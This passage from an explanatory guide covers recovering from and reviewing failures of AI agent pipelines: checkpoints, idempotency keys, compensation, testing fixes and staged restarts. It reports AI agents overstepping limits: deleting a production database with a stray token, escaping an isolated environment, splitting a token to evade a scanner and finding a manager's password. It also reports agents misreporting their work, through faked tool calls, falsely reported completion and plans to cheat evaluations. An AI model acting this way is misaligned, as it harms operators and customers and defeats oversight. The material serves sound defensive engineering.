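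Another customer had already lost data through the same command. On 13 April, the customer was trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*, Railway support forum). A Railway employee replied that API deletions are permanent and have no grace period, that this was documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Nobody in the thread mentions an AI agent.

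After the PocketOS case, a customer who had lost bookings, customer data and financial records asked Railway for the same kind of recovery. A command inside the database had removed the tables but left the storage volume intact, as docrocket-mad describes in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. According to the accepted answer in the thread, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, but Railway couldn't reverse a single database command unless the customer had made backups. The customer had copied the damaged files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the data from the database's log of changes. This thread doesn't mention an agent either, and it closed before the attempt had finished.

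These two threads support the view that PocketOS suffered an ordinary failure of access control and backup. Someone had left a long-lived and far too permissive token on a disk, and Railway, the provider, had protected one route to deletion but not the other. A human had made the same irreversible call earlier that month. A token limited to another project would have stopped the agent. Railway's fix was to add a delay before permanent deletion, which also protects customers from careless people and faulty scripts.

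The argument for calling the PocketOS deletion a new kind of failure is that nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent went from an unrelated problem to a stored credential and then to a destructive command, and the company had no reason to review a deletion it had never planned. By contrast, antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, and a deployment script makes only the calls its author wrote. Abdelwahab argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that after a mistake it tends to carry on and may make things worse.

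Each view is right about part of the problem. Recovery depended entirely on ordinary backups, so a protocol needs no special theory of agents to restore a deleted volume. But an agent makes it more likely that a forgotten token or an unprotected command will be used, so weaknesses that an operator could once tolerate become urgent. The inventory should list each destructive action separately for every interface the agent can reach and every layer of the system. At Railway, the ability to undo a deletion differed in each of three cases: deleting a volume through the dashboard, deleting it through the API, and dropping the tables inside it.

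### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's own state that the harness can use to resume a run. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the checkpoints of several agent systems and found three main kinds.

| Checkpoint | Example systems | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Messages, progress, intermediate results and pending steps |
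| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files, with some or all of the conversation |
| Whole machine | E2B | Files, memory and running programs in an isolated environment |

None of them restores a bank account, a mailbox or another company's database. The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a random checkpoint in each run and continued from there. In 67.2% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint left out some part of the agent system that affected the task, and that part came back in a different version. In 67.7%, the agent took a different path after the restore, in a way that could change the result. Only 2.3% of runs left an outside effect that the restored agent no longer had on record, but few of the tasks involved outside services, so this figure is weak evidence about a pipeline that makes payments.

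In 28% of runs, a checkpoint combined states from different moments. All of these cases came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore files without restoring the conversation to the same point. The conversation may then include a passed test for a file when the version on disk is earlier and untested. E2B, which saves memory and files together, avoided this problem but couldn't restore anything outside its environment.

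Even a complete restore of the agent may bring the fault back. For the 95 failed runs in the Villanova study, Wang and colleagues also had the annotator judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The annotator judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The other four had contaminated shared state, which restoring one agent wouldn't fix. These judgements are again based on logs, and none of the runs required reversing a payment.

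If an agent in the refund pipeline misreads a clear policy page once, returning to the end of step 2 gives it a fair chance of reading the page correctly. If the page itself wrongly gives a limit of 60 days, or someone has shortened the prompt, the agent will probably approve the late return again. Staff therefore need to correct whatever the agent reads before they restore the agent.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that tries to avoid such repetition. It returns the agent's context and its environment to the same checkpoint, then adds a note on what the abandoned attempt revealed, such as an assumption that proved false. It reuses the logged results of earlier tool calls instead of repeating the calls. This could help an agent that has understood its mistake, but the agent writes the note itself, so the note wouldn't correct a wrong policy limit that the agent never questioned.

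### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint after step 7, the bank pays in step 8, and the harness crashes before saving the result. When it restarts from the checkpoint, the payment still appears outstanding.

Frameworks differ in whether they repeat completed work when a run resumes, and their documentation isn't always reliable. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks. CrewAI ran completed work again after a restore, although its documentation promised it would not. LangGraph repeated recorded work after a crash but not after a planned pause. LlamaIndex Workflows may repeat a step and warns developers to make repeating it safe. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each usually carried out the waiting action, so two employees who both press "resume" could cause two payments. Before deployment, the shop should kill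 the harness just after a test payment, restart it and count the payments.

Banks and payment companies often guard against repeated requests. The sender attaches a unique reference, and the receiver ignores a second request with the same one. This works when an ordinary program retries, because it resends exactly the same request, but a restored agent writes the request again from the beginning. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that rounding in the hardware can change the wording even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If the agent also generates a new reference, the bank treats the request as a new payment.

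The researchers tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that returned to a checkpoint after a payment, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. This is a small test of one model, but their survey of 12 agent frameworks also found user reports of repeated tool calls, including resent emails and repeated charges. None of the 12 frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once.

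A restore can also let an agent reuse an approval. If a manager approves one deletion and a restore returns the agent to the moment before it used that approval, the agent has the approval again and no record of using it. In the test, the simulated service accepted both reused approvals when it checked only whether they were genuine, and rejected them when it kept a list of used approvals. The shop should keep that list outside the agent's state.

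*ACRFence* is also the name of the remedy Zheng and colleagues propose, which would log every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier result without a new payment. If the recipient or amount differed, the system would block the call until someone or something explicitly opened a new branch of the run. The researchers haven't built it yet, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes. For refunds, ordinary code could avoid that risk by comparing the order number, recipient and amount.

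### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. An idempotency key is a reference that makes a payment idempotent. The harness should create the key from the order number and the purpose, such as "order 4711, refund 1", so that it stays the same however the model words its request. If the bank works like the payment company Stripe, it returns the original result when it receives the same key and details again, and rejects the key if the amount has changed. The harness assigns a new number to a second refund for another item in the same order.

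Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. Services lost messages, delivered them twice or carried them out late, and a hidden record tracked what had happened. The right remedy depended on the fault. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, because no error message prompted them to check.

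A single negative answer from the bank is therefore not enough to justify another attempt. Without a key, a retry is safe only after

longest possible processing time + delay before the payment appears in the records

If a payment can take up to ten minutes to process and another two to appear, staff must wait 12 minutes before asking the bank. Waiting works less well when the delay has no firm upper limit. In one of Li's experiments, requests could arrive up to two hours late. Waiting up to an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. With keys on every write, the agents produced exactly one effect in 92% of runs, in under a minute.

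Adding idempotency keys to all services cut the overall share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from agents that changed the key on retry, which is a good reason to let the harness attach the key.

Retries can still duplicate an action if the receiving service ignores the key. Sah and colleagues cut off the reply after a successful action in 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, and simple retries created a duplicate in 53% of trials. Attaching keys to every request reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services honoured them. Those three had no duplicates. The main tests used two small models, but a service without duplicate protection would treat a larger model's repeated request the same way.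 The shop's inventory should therefore state which services honour keys and how long they remember them.

If a service doesn't honour keys, the safest response to an unknown result is to stop. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, blocks any automatic repeat until it has enough evidence of what happened. One of Li's results supports stopping. The strongest models caused fewer duplicates on services that gave them no way to check (13%) than on those that did (28–31%), because they usually asked a person when they couldn't check. Their own reports were poor evidence of whether a duplicate had occurred, since in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

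### Compensating actions and a log of effects

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate payments, but if the original payment was wrong, the shop needs a compensating action to undo it. Database designers have long used sagas, which split a long transaction into smaller ones and give each its own compensating action. If a trip booking fails because no car is available, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight.

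*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail and may not reverse every consequence. For example, a customer charged twice may pay an overdraft fee before the refund arrives. Li therefore still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

The harness needs to log the effects it releases so that they can be compensated later. Before each outside action, it should record the run, the step, the key and the intended effect, marked as pending. Afterwards it adds the result and the other party's reference. If the harness crashes in between, staff can see from the pending entry that the action, such as a payment, may have gone through. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking each outside effect to the records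 that justified it, so that staff who later find a bad record can trace its effects. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback, so an operator shouldn't expect its framework to supply such a log.

The order of compensation follows the dependencies between actions. *SagaLLM* (2025), an early system for applying sagas to language model agents, builds each compensation from the stored inputs and outputs of the original step and orders them with a dependency graph. RAC reads its log backwards so that it undoes each action before the ones that action relied on. *Mnemosyne* (2026) adds two rules. Every correction is made as a new record without deleting anything, which also keeps the evidence that investigators will need, and related changes are reversed together.

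A written repair procedure can also save time. Perera and colleagues report that, on complex problems, RAC used 1.5 to 8 times less time and fewer tokens than recovery methods in which a language model makes and revises a plan. RAC follows an order of steps set in code, although it may still use a model to find a missing compensation.

Effects that nobody can compensate for need to be delayed instead. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out reversible actions immediately but holds emails and similar actions until the related work has succeeded. In a test with 1,000 emails, it blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released the other 500. The system depends on someone having classified every tool correctly. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system that holds outside effects and checks the whole sequence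 of actions before releasing them.

*Atomix* also helped agents finish simulated customer service tasks when 30% of tool calls were made to fail. Agents using it completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects, compared with 0% to 7% for six of the alternatives. But replaying from a checkpoint achieved 53%, which is too close to show which method is better. The test is therefore better evidence for combining several recovery methods than for replacing checkpoints, and the advantage of *Atomix* is clearer for emails than for ordinary recovery.

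At the shop, the harness could hold the email in step 9 until the ledger entry exists and ordinary code has matched it with the bank's record. The customer would get the email a little later, but the shop would avoid sending some wrong messages. The check wouldn't stop an email about a refund the shop should have refused, because the ledger and the bank's record would show the same wrong payment.

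### Undoing 225 wrong refunds

Ten days after the prompt for step 3 was changed, about 225 refunds have gone wrong without being flagged. Staff have already been correcting the roughly 2,000 failures that the final check flagged. Suppose they have now rechecked all the remaining runs from those ten days and found the 225.

The reliabilities assumed earlier give a rough idea of what they will find. In about 193 cases, the first error came in steps 1 to 8, so the customer received the wrong amount or the wrong decision. In about 16, the payment was right but the email was wrong, and in about 16 more, only the ledger entry was wrong. Suppose 130 of the 193 customers received too much and 63 too little.

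| Work | Cases | Class | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ledger entries | 16 | Restorable | Add a correcting entry from the bank's record |
| Underpayments and wrong refusals | 63 | Compensable | Pay the difference |
| Overpayments | 130 | Compensable | Ask for the excess or accept the loss |
| Wrong emails | 209 | Irreversible | Send one follow-up to each customer |

The email row includes the 193 customers with wrong payments, since step 9 emailed them the wrong decision or amount. Their ledger entries should stay because they match what the bank did. When the shop corrects a payment, it adds a second entry beside the first.

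Staff should work in this order:

1. Keep payments on hold and bring back the earlier prompt, so that no new run adds to the list.
2. Ask the bank what it paid on each of the 225 orders, and settle every payment still marked as pending.
3. Correct the 16 ledger entries.
4. Look for later runs that used any of the wrong records.
5. Pay the 63 customers who received too little.
6. Decide what to do about the overpayments.
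7. Write to the customers.

The ledger comes before the payments because step 5 of the pipeline and anyone making a correction read it to see what a customer has already received.

If a ledger entry is missing and the customer asks again, step 5 allows a second refund, just as it can after a badly timed stop. Every step of the second run works properly on the record it has, so a search for faulty steps would miss it. Staff have to search the trajectories for every run that read one of the wrong entries. If they find three second refunds, the number of overpayments rises to 133. In each case, they should ask for the second payment back and leave the first alone.

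Wrong entries can also affect decisions about other orders. If the fraud check in step 6 counts a customer's past refunds, a wrong entry may have led it to refuse a later request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that compensation becomes harder once other agents' actions are mixed with those of the faulty run. Staff should repair the original order and any decisions that relied on it as one case.

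The 63 underpayments are the simplest to compensate, because the shop needs nobody's agreement to pay what it owes. Ordinary code should make these payments from a list that an employee has approved, with a separate key for each correction. The first five can go out before the rest, so staff can check them against the bank's record. If the program crashes after 40 payments, staff can rerun the whole list, and a bank that honours the keys will ignore the first 40.

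Whether to ask customers to return overpayments is a business decision. At an average of $60, the original 130 overpayments come to $7,800. If half the customers would return the money and each request costs $15 in staff time, the shop would recover about $3,900 and spend $1,950. For overpayments below $30, asking would cost more than it recovers. The customers did nothing wrong, and some will have spent the money, so the manager responsible for refunds may prefer to write off more than this calculation suggests.

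Follow-up emails have to wait until the payments have been corrected, although a strict reversal of the pipeline would deal with the emails (step 9) before the payments (step 8). A follow-up email makes a new statement rather than withdrawing the first, and that statement should be true when it arrives. For an overpayment, the email can include the request to return the money. The exception is an email that disclosed one customer's details to another, which staff should deal with at once because the legal deadline may already be running.

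The shop then needs to record each of the 225 cases as corrected, written off or unresolved. If four of the 63 payments fail because customers have closed their accounts, those four stay on the list, assigned to a named employee, until the shop finds another way to pay the customers.

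## Testing a fix and restarting the pipeline

After correcting the 225 cases, the shop has to decide when its agents may pay customers again. Staff have restored the earlier prompt for step 3, and an engineer has added a rule to the harness that refuses payment for any return made after 30 days. An agent can handle a request correctly once and wrongly the next time, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the fix works. The shop needs many test runs and a gradual restart.

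### How many clean runs are enough

Some of this variation comes from the provider's servers, because the way they batch requests can change the output (*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, 2026). *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) adds that tools read data that has changed since the incident and that retries change how many times a step runs.

Suppose the failure still occurs in a share f of runs. If the runs are independent, n of them all come out clean with probability (1 − f)^n. When that probability is only 5%, a team that sees n clean runs can be 95% confident that the true rate is below f. The number of runs it needs therefore solves

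(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

For small rates, n is about 3/f. A single clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%.

A fix's failure rate has to be well below the limit for the fix to pass reliably. A fix that fails 1 time in 100 has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 runs without a failure, and one that fails 1 time in 1,000 has an 86% chance. A team that wants to tolerate one failure needs 236 runs and must decide this before it starts. If it instead repeats the set of 149 runs until one set has no failures, a fix that still fails 1 time in 50 has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

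The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so 149 repeats of one customer's request show only how the agent handles that request. It also assumes that the conditions resemble those of the incident, which for the shop means testing late returns rather than whatever requests arrive.

The check must also recognise the failure. If it catches only half of the wrong payments, 149 clean results limit the true rate of wrong payments to 4% instead of 2%. If it contains the same mistake as the agent, clean results are not evidence that the fix works. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into software checks on an agent's tool calls, measures violations with separate, hand-written rules partly for this reason. The shop should likewise compare its test results with decisions made by staff, not with the new rule.

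### Choosing the test cases

Staff rechecked ten days of runs during the repair work, so the shop now has about 10,000 requests with known right answers, which make good test material. If a tenth of these are late returns, and late returns account for all the extra errors under the shortened prompt, then that prompt must have produced wrong answers for about half of the late returns.

Staff should first run the faulty version on 20 of these late returns. About ten should fail. If none do, the test setup doesn't reproduce the incident, and clean runs of the repaired version wouldn't show that the repair worked. Staff can then run the repaired version on 149 other late returns and count any payments the harness would have released. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take a month's worth of late returns.

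The next group of cases contains variants of the same return, which can arrive on day 29, 30, 31 or 61, in a short angry message or a long polite one. Princeton also recommends renaming data fields, changing the order of tool results and injecting faults. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests checking how results relate to each other instead of their exact wording. At the shop, adding a greeting should never change a decision, and a later return date should never turn a refusal into an approval.

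Testing the fix on ordinary cases shows whether it has broken something else. Some of these cases should closely resemble the incident. To test AIR for false alarms, Xiao and colleagues paired a dangerous task, putting a fork in a microwave, with a harmless one, putting a potato in it. For the shop, a 29-day return is the equivalent of the harmless task.

Tests on a narrow set of ordinary cases can miss real damage, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline, the company added a line to its coding agent's prompt to limit the length of answers. After the release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

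The shop can't demand a perfect score on ordinary cases, because step 3 has always failed in about 2% of runs. In 300 cases, it would expect six errors. If it rejects the fix at 13 or more errors, it has a less than 1% chance of rejecting a fix that leaves the failure rate unchanged, and about a 98% chance of catching one that raises the rate to 7%.

Smaller declines take far more runs to detect. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 trials per scenario. The number grows with the inverse square of the drop, so a three-point drop would take about 1,100 trials. Bhardwaj therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail, which stops a team from treating too little evidence as a pass.

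The cost of testing depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates $25,000–75,000 for 50 scenarios with 100 trials each, at $5–15 per complex run, but the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. At those prices, 149 runs cost between $4.50 and $2,235. Sequential testing, which stops once the evidence is sufficient, cut the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. It saves the shop most when a fix is bad, because a test that allows no failures ends at the first one, while a good fix still needs all 149 runs.

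*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) proposes another way to reduce testing, by choosing a small set of cases that represents the agent's different patterns of behaviour. The shop could select its ordinary cases this way, but should keep every case from the incident.

### Recorded results or a copy of the live environment

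A test can take parts of the original run from its record or carry everything out again.

| Method | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the record | Ordinary code between the steps | Any change to a prompt, model or tool |
| Recorded tool results, live model | A new prompt or model, given the original facts | Tool calls that the original run never made |
| Recorded model request, live tool | A new limit inside a tool | Requests that a model might make instead |
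| Everything live, in a copy of the environment | How the repaired steps work together | Differences between the copy and the real systems |

Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, records the input and output wherever an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses a route. In one of its six test incidents, the agent took the refund amount from the order number. If a replay of that incident uses only recorded outputs, the payment tool never runs, so the replay returns the same wrong refund whether or not an engineer has added a limit to the tool.

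Chronicle can instead supply the model's original request from the record and run the payment tool live. In all six incidents, these tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code, while tests using a full recording rejected both. The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and simulated the model, so the results are evidence that the method works in principle but don't show that it would catch most real faults.

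They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, and none of the others let the original harmful action through. But 110 changes were undetectable from these recordings, because each recording contains only one input. For example, replaying a recorded $80 refund can't reveal a mistake in the code for refunds above $500.

Recordings also leave out hidden information such as the time. If step 3 uses the computer's clock to count the days since purchase, a return made 20 days after purchase will appear to be made after 34 days when staff replay it two weeks later. The test should supply the original date.

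The most useful way to test a changed prompt is what *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay. The model works through the case again using the recorded order and policy page, and no payment can go out. If the model tries to look up something that isn't in the record, such as the customer's earlier orders, the harness should stop the test and mark it inconclusive.

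A copy of the environment can answer such requests. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a simulated environment in which developers can return to an earlier event, edit a step and continue from there. The shop could change a return date before step 3 and watch the effect on steps 4 to 10. *VERSE* (2026) repeats recorded commands in a fresh copy of the original software and counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. Two replays are reasonable because VERSE calls no model during them. With a live model, two clean runs would rule out only failure rates above 78%.

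A bank's test system may accept payments that its live system would reject, and it probably responds faster. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replays of internal incidents with new safeguards in place. It warns that the model doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. If the model doesn't repeat the faulty action, the replay hasn't tested the safeguard against it.

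### What each kind of fix leaves open

| Fix | Example at the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Tell the model that the limit is 30 days | The model may overlook it or follow a conflicting text |
| Rule enforced in software | The harness refuses payment for late returns | Cases that code can't judge, and exceptions nobody wrote down |
| Narrower permission | The agent's bank login can't pay more than $200 | Wrong payments below the limit |
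| Removed step | Ordinary code applies the limit instead of the model | A mistake in the code affects every run |
| Changed model | A newer model reads the policy | New kinds of mistake |

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the quickest fix but the weakest. OpenAI told one long-running agent to post its results only to the company's chat, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to post on GitHub. The agent spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when the isolation blocked them, so a conflict between instructions that is harmless with one model can cause an incident with a more capable one.

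Rules enforced in software apply even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. In one simulated airline, the written policy includes two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds a software check that blocks forbidden changes before they take effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares agents with and without such enforcement on airline and retail tasks, with the written policy in both prompts. Where agents broke the policy without enforcement, adding it improved compliance without reducing task success.

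But only part of a policy can be written as code. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the rules that software can enforce on tool calls in three simulated businesses, and two of its 45 rules are stricter than the written policies. The shop's new rule may also be stricter than its policy. If the policy makes an exception for faulty shoes, the harness will now refuse those customers too, so it should send them to a person.

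A rule should also test what an action does, not how it looks. When a scanner blocked an OpenAI agent from using an access token, the agent split the token into two disguised pieces and put them together later. An agent could just as easily get around a rule that searches payment notes for the words "late return", even by accident, so the shop's rule should use the dates in the order record.

Closing the known routes may not be enough. OpenAI had blocked several before its evaluations resumed on 7 July, and its agents found new ones the next day. Narrower permissions limit the damage from faults that nobody foresaw.

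When a decision follows a clear rule, the best fix is often to have ordinary code make it instead of the model. The 30-day limit is such a rule, so code could apply it and leave only the unclear cases to the model.

Sometimes the fault is outside the model. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed Magentic-One runs and found that in 26, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A harness that reported the failure would have prevented the false answer, but a better prompt or model wouldn't have.

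AIR's harness blocks actions but relies on the agent to judge whether its plan matches a blocking rule. Xiao and colleagues ran the same risky tasks three times, with no blocking rules in the first round, and found that a few rules covered many related incidents. Nine rules cut the code agent's incidents from 54 in 100 tasks to none. The household agent ended with 11 rules and the browser agent with six.

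The experiment had no group that ran all three rounds without rules, so it doesn't show how much the counts vary when nothing is changed. Chance can't plausibly explain the code agent's improvement, but the browser result is less certain. Even if an agent has zero incidents in 100 tasks, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### A restart in four stages

Tests can't reproduce everything real customers do, so the shop should return control to the agents gradually. The limits below are based on the usual error rate of 2% at step 3.

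| Stage | What the agents may do | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow runs | Process live requests while the harness holds all outside actions and staff issue the refunds | 149 late returns without a wrong approval for payment, and at most 12 errors at step 3 in 300 other requests | One late return wrongly approved for payment, or 13 errors: return to repair |
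| 2. Human approval | Prepare payments, which a person checks and releases | At most 33 errors at step 3 in 1,000 decisions, and reviewers catch 19 of 20 planted errors | 34 errors, or a late return that gets past the rule: return to repair |
| 3. Capped share | Pay a random 10% of requests without approval, up to $200 each | At most 12 errors at step 3 in 300 audited decisions, and every payment matches the bank's record | 13 errors or an unexplained payment: return to stage 2 |
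| 4. Full service | Handle all requests | None | 13 errors in a daily audit of 300 during the first week, or 7 in 100 afterwards: return to stage 2 |

At every stage, staff should hold all payments if an agent does, or tries to do, anything that justifies declaring an incident immediately, such as using a forbidden system. OpenAI judged all the actions its new safeguards missed in the replays to be low-severity. One was a command that timed out but would otherwise have ended every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine. OpenAI then restored limited internal access under monitoring and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

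With about 100 late returns a day, the shadow runs take a day and a half. Stage 2 includes planted errors to test the reviewers, because a low error count may only mean that they approve everything. Reviewers who notice 80% of errors have about a 7% chance of catching at least 19 of 20. The harness must mark the planted payments so that it can never send them.

Stage 3 is meant to test real payments, emails and ledger entries without a person in between. It also limits the cost of a mistake. If the original fault returned, it would add about four wrong refunds a day, worth $250, instead of 42 worth $2,500. Stage 3 is a poor test for late returns because it includes about 30 of them in three days, only enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10.

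Checking 1,000 decisions at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is a lot of work for a severity 3 incident. If the 300 ordinary test cases show no decline, the shop could take only late returns through the stages and let other requests resume. That would require about five hours of checking a day. The saving depends on the order record reliably showing which returns are late. After an incident in which an agent exceeded its permission, the shop should take all requests through the stages.

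Nobody should make other changes to the pipeline during the restart. If an engineer edits the prompt in stage 3, the earlier results came from a different version of the pipeline, so the count starts again at stage 1.

### When the provider changes the model

The provider can make such a change too. Bhardwaj gives an illustrative example, with no named company, of a support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% after a silent model update. Anthropic has documented a real but milder case from March and April 2026, when it made three changes, including the limit on answer length. The changes affected its coding agent and its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not direct access to the models. A team could have kept the same model and still seen its agent change.

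One of these changes lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another contained a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it. A refund that waits two hours for human approval could trigger a fault like this, but a test that approves everything immediately would miss it, so some of the shop's test runs should include a long pause.

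The harness should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, set the amount of reasoning explicitly, and record both with every run, along with the version of any agent kit. If any of these changes unexpectedly, the harness should return the pipeline to human approval without waiting for errors. When the provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the shop should begin shadow runs with the replacement while the old version is still available.

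Some changes don't show up in a version number. Princeton recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to detect unnoticed declines in performance. Each week, the shop could rerun the same 300 ordinary cases and 149 late returns and compare the results with those from the restart. It should also rerun them whenever the daily audit raises an alarm. If the results have worsened although nobody at the shop has changed anything, the provider's software is a likely cause. If the results haven't worsened, staff should first look at what customers are now asking for.

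## Reviewing the incident

The tests before the restart can show that the shop's fix works, but the post-incident review has to explain how a shortened prompt reached live customers and why 225 wrong refunds went out unflagged. The reviewers gather the evidence, rebuild the trajectories of some wrong refunds, find where the error entered, ask why each check failed and assign changes. A review of an ordinary outage follows much the same steps, but an agent leaves different evidence, and some of it disappears quickly.

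### What the harness must have logged

Some systems save only what each agent wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hampers an investigation. They collected complete records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including all inputs, tool results and settings, and had experts mark the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. They then gave an AI investigator different parts of the records.

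| Records available | Named the right component | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No settings or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The researchers also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, which records only outputs. They concluded that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

Inputs matter because the same output can be a mistake in one run and correct in another. If the refund agent received a policy with a 30-day limit and approved a return after 45 days, the agent made the error. But if the harness gave it an old page with a 60-day limit, the agent applied that page correctly, and the error came from the page.

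| Record | Question it answers about a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Complete input to every model call | Did the input contain the 30-day limit? |
| Versions of the model, prompt, harness and settings | Which runs used the shortened prompt? |
| Tool calls with arguments, results and exact times | What did the agent ask the bank to pay, and what did the bank reply? |
| Memory reads and writes | Which later runs used a wrong entry? |
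| Messages between agents | What information about the approval reached step 7? |
| Permissions and approvals | What could the agent do, and who released the payment? |

Chen and colleagues captured most of this without changing the agents' code, using a small program that ran between the agents and the model provider and copied every request and response. The shop would still have to log approvals and memory changes separately, because they can happen outside a model call.

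The log also has to be accurate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which deals with the attack on Hugging Face, reports that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained faked tool calls. The agents had replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. For payments, the shop should therefore compare its log with the bank's record, which its agents can't edit.

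### The privacy cost of keeping it

A complete input contains the customer's name, address, purchases and complaint. If the shop keeps everything for 90 days, it holds about 90,000 such requests, and one break-in could expose them all.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period when an investigation requires it. It suggests longer periods for riskier work, such as making purchases. Incident reports can leave out personal details as long as investigators can ask for the full logs.

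Anthropic's policy was reportedly to keep most inputs and outputs for 30 days, which can be too short. OpenAI's staff documented the intrusion into the Medicare portal 55 days after it happened, by going through old runs. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so their own logs may be the only copy.

The shop could keep full logs for 90 days and after that only the versions, decisions and amounts. When someone declares an incident, the harness should suspend deletion for the runs involved. The harness should also remove passwords and card numbers before anything enters the log, and replace names with codes whose key is stored elsewhere. Agents shouldn't be able to search the logs, since one has already found a manager's password in an old support ticket. A fault found after four months will be hard to reconstruct, and the manager who sets the 90-day limit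 should accept that in writing.

### What an agent's own explanation is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, the agent produced what HotHardware presented in its headline as a confession. Such a statement can give investigators a lead, but it isn't evidence. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model writes new text based on the question and whatever part of the log is still in its input. It has no record of the computation behind the earlier action, and an angry question may well draw an apology whatever the cause was. Railway's record of the deletion request and the token's permissions are much better evidence of what happened at PocketOS.

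Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is more useful. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. But they also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that such reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models penalised for reasoning about cheating may hide it. In the Hugging Face incident, the written reasoning was probably more truthful than the record of actions. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the actions in their transcripts but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why.

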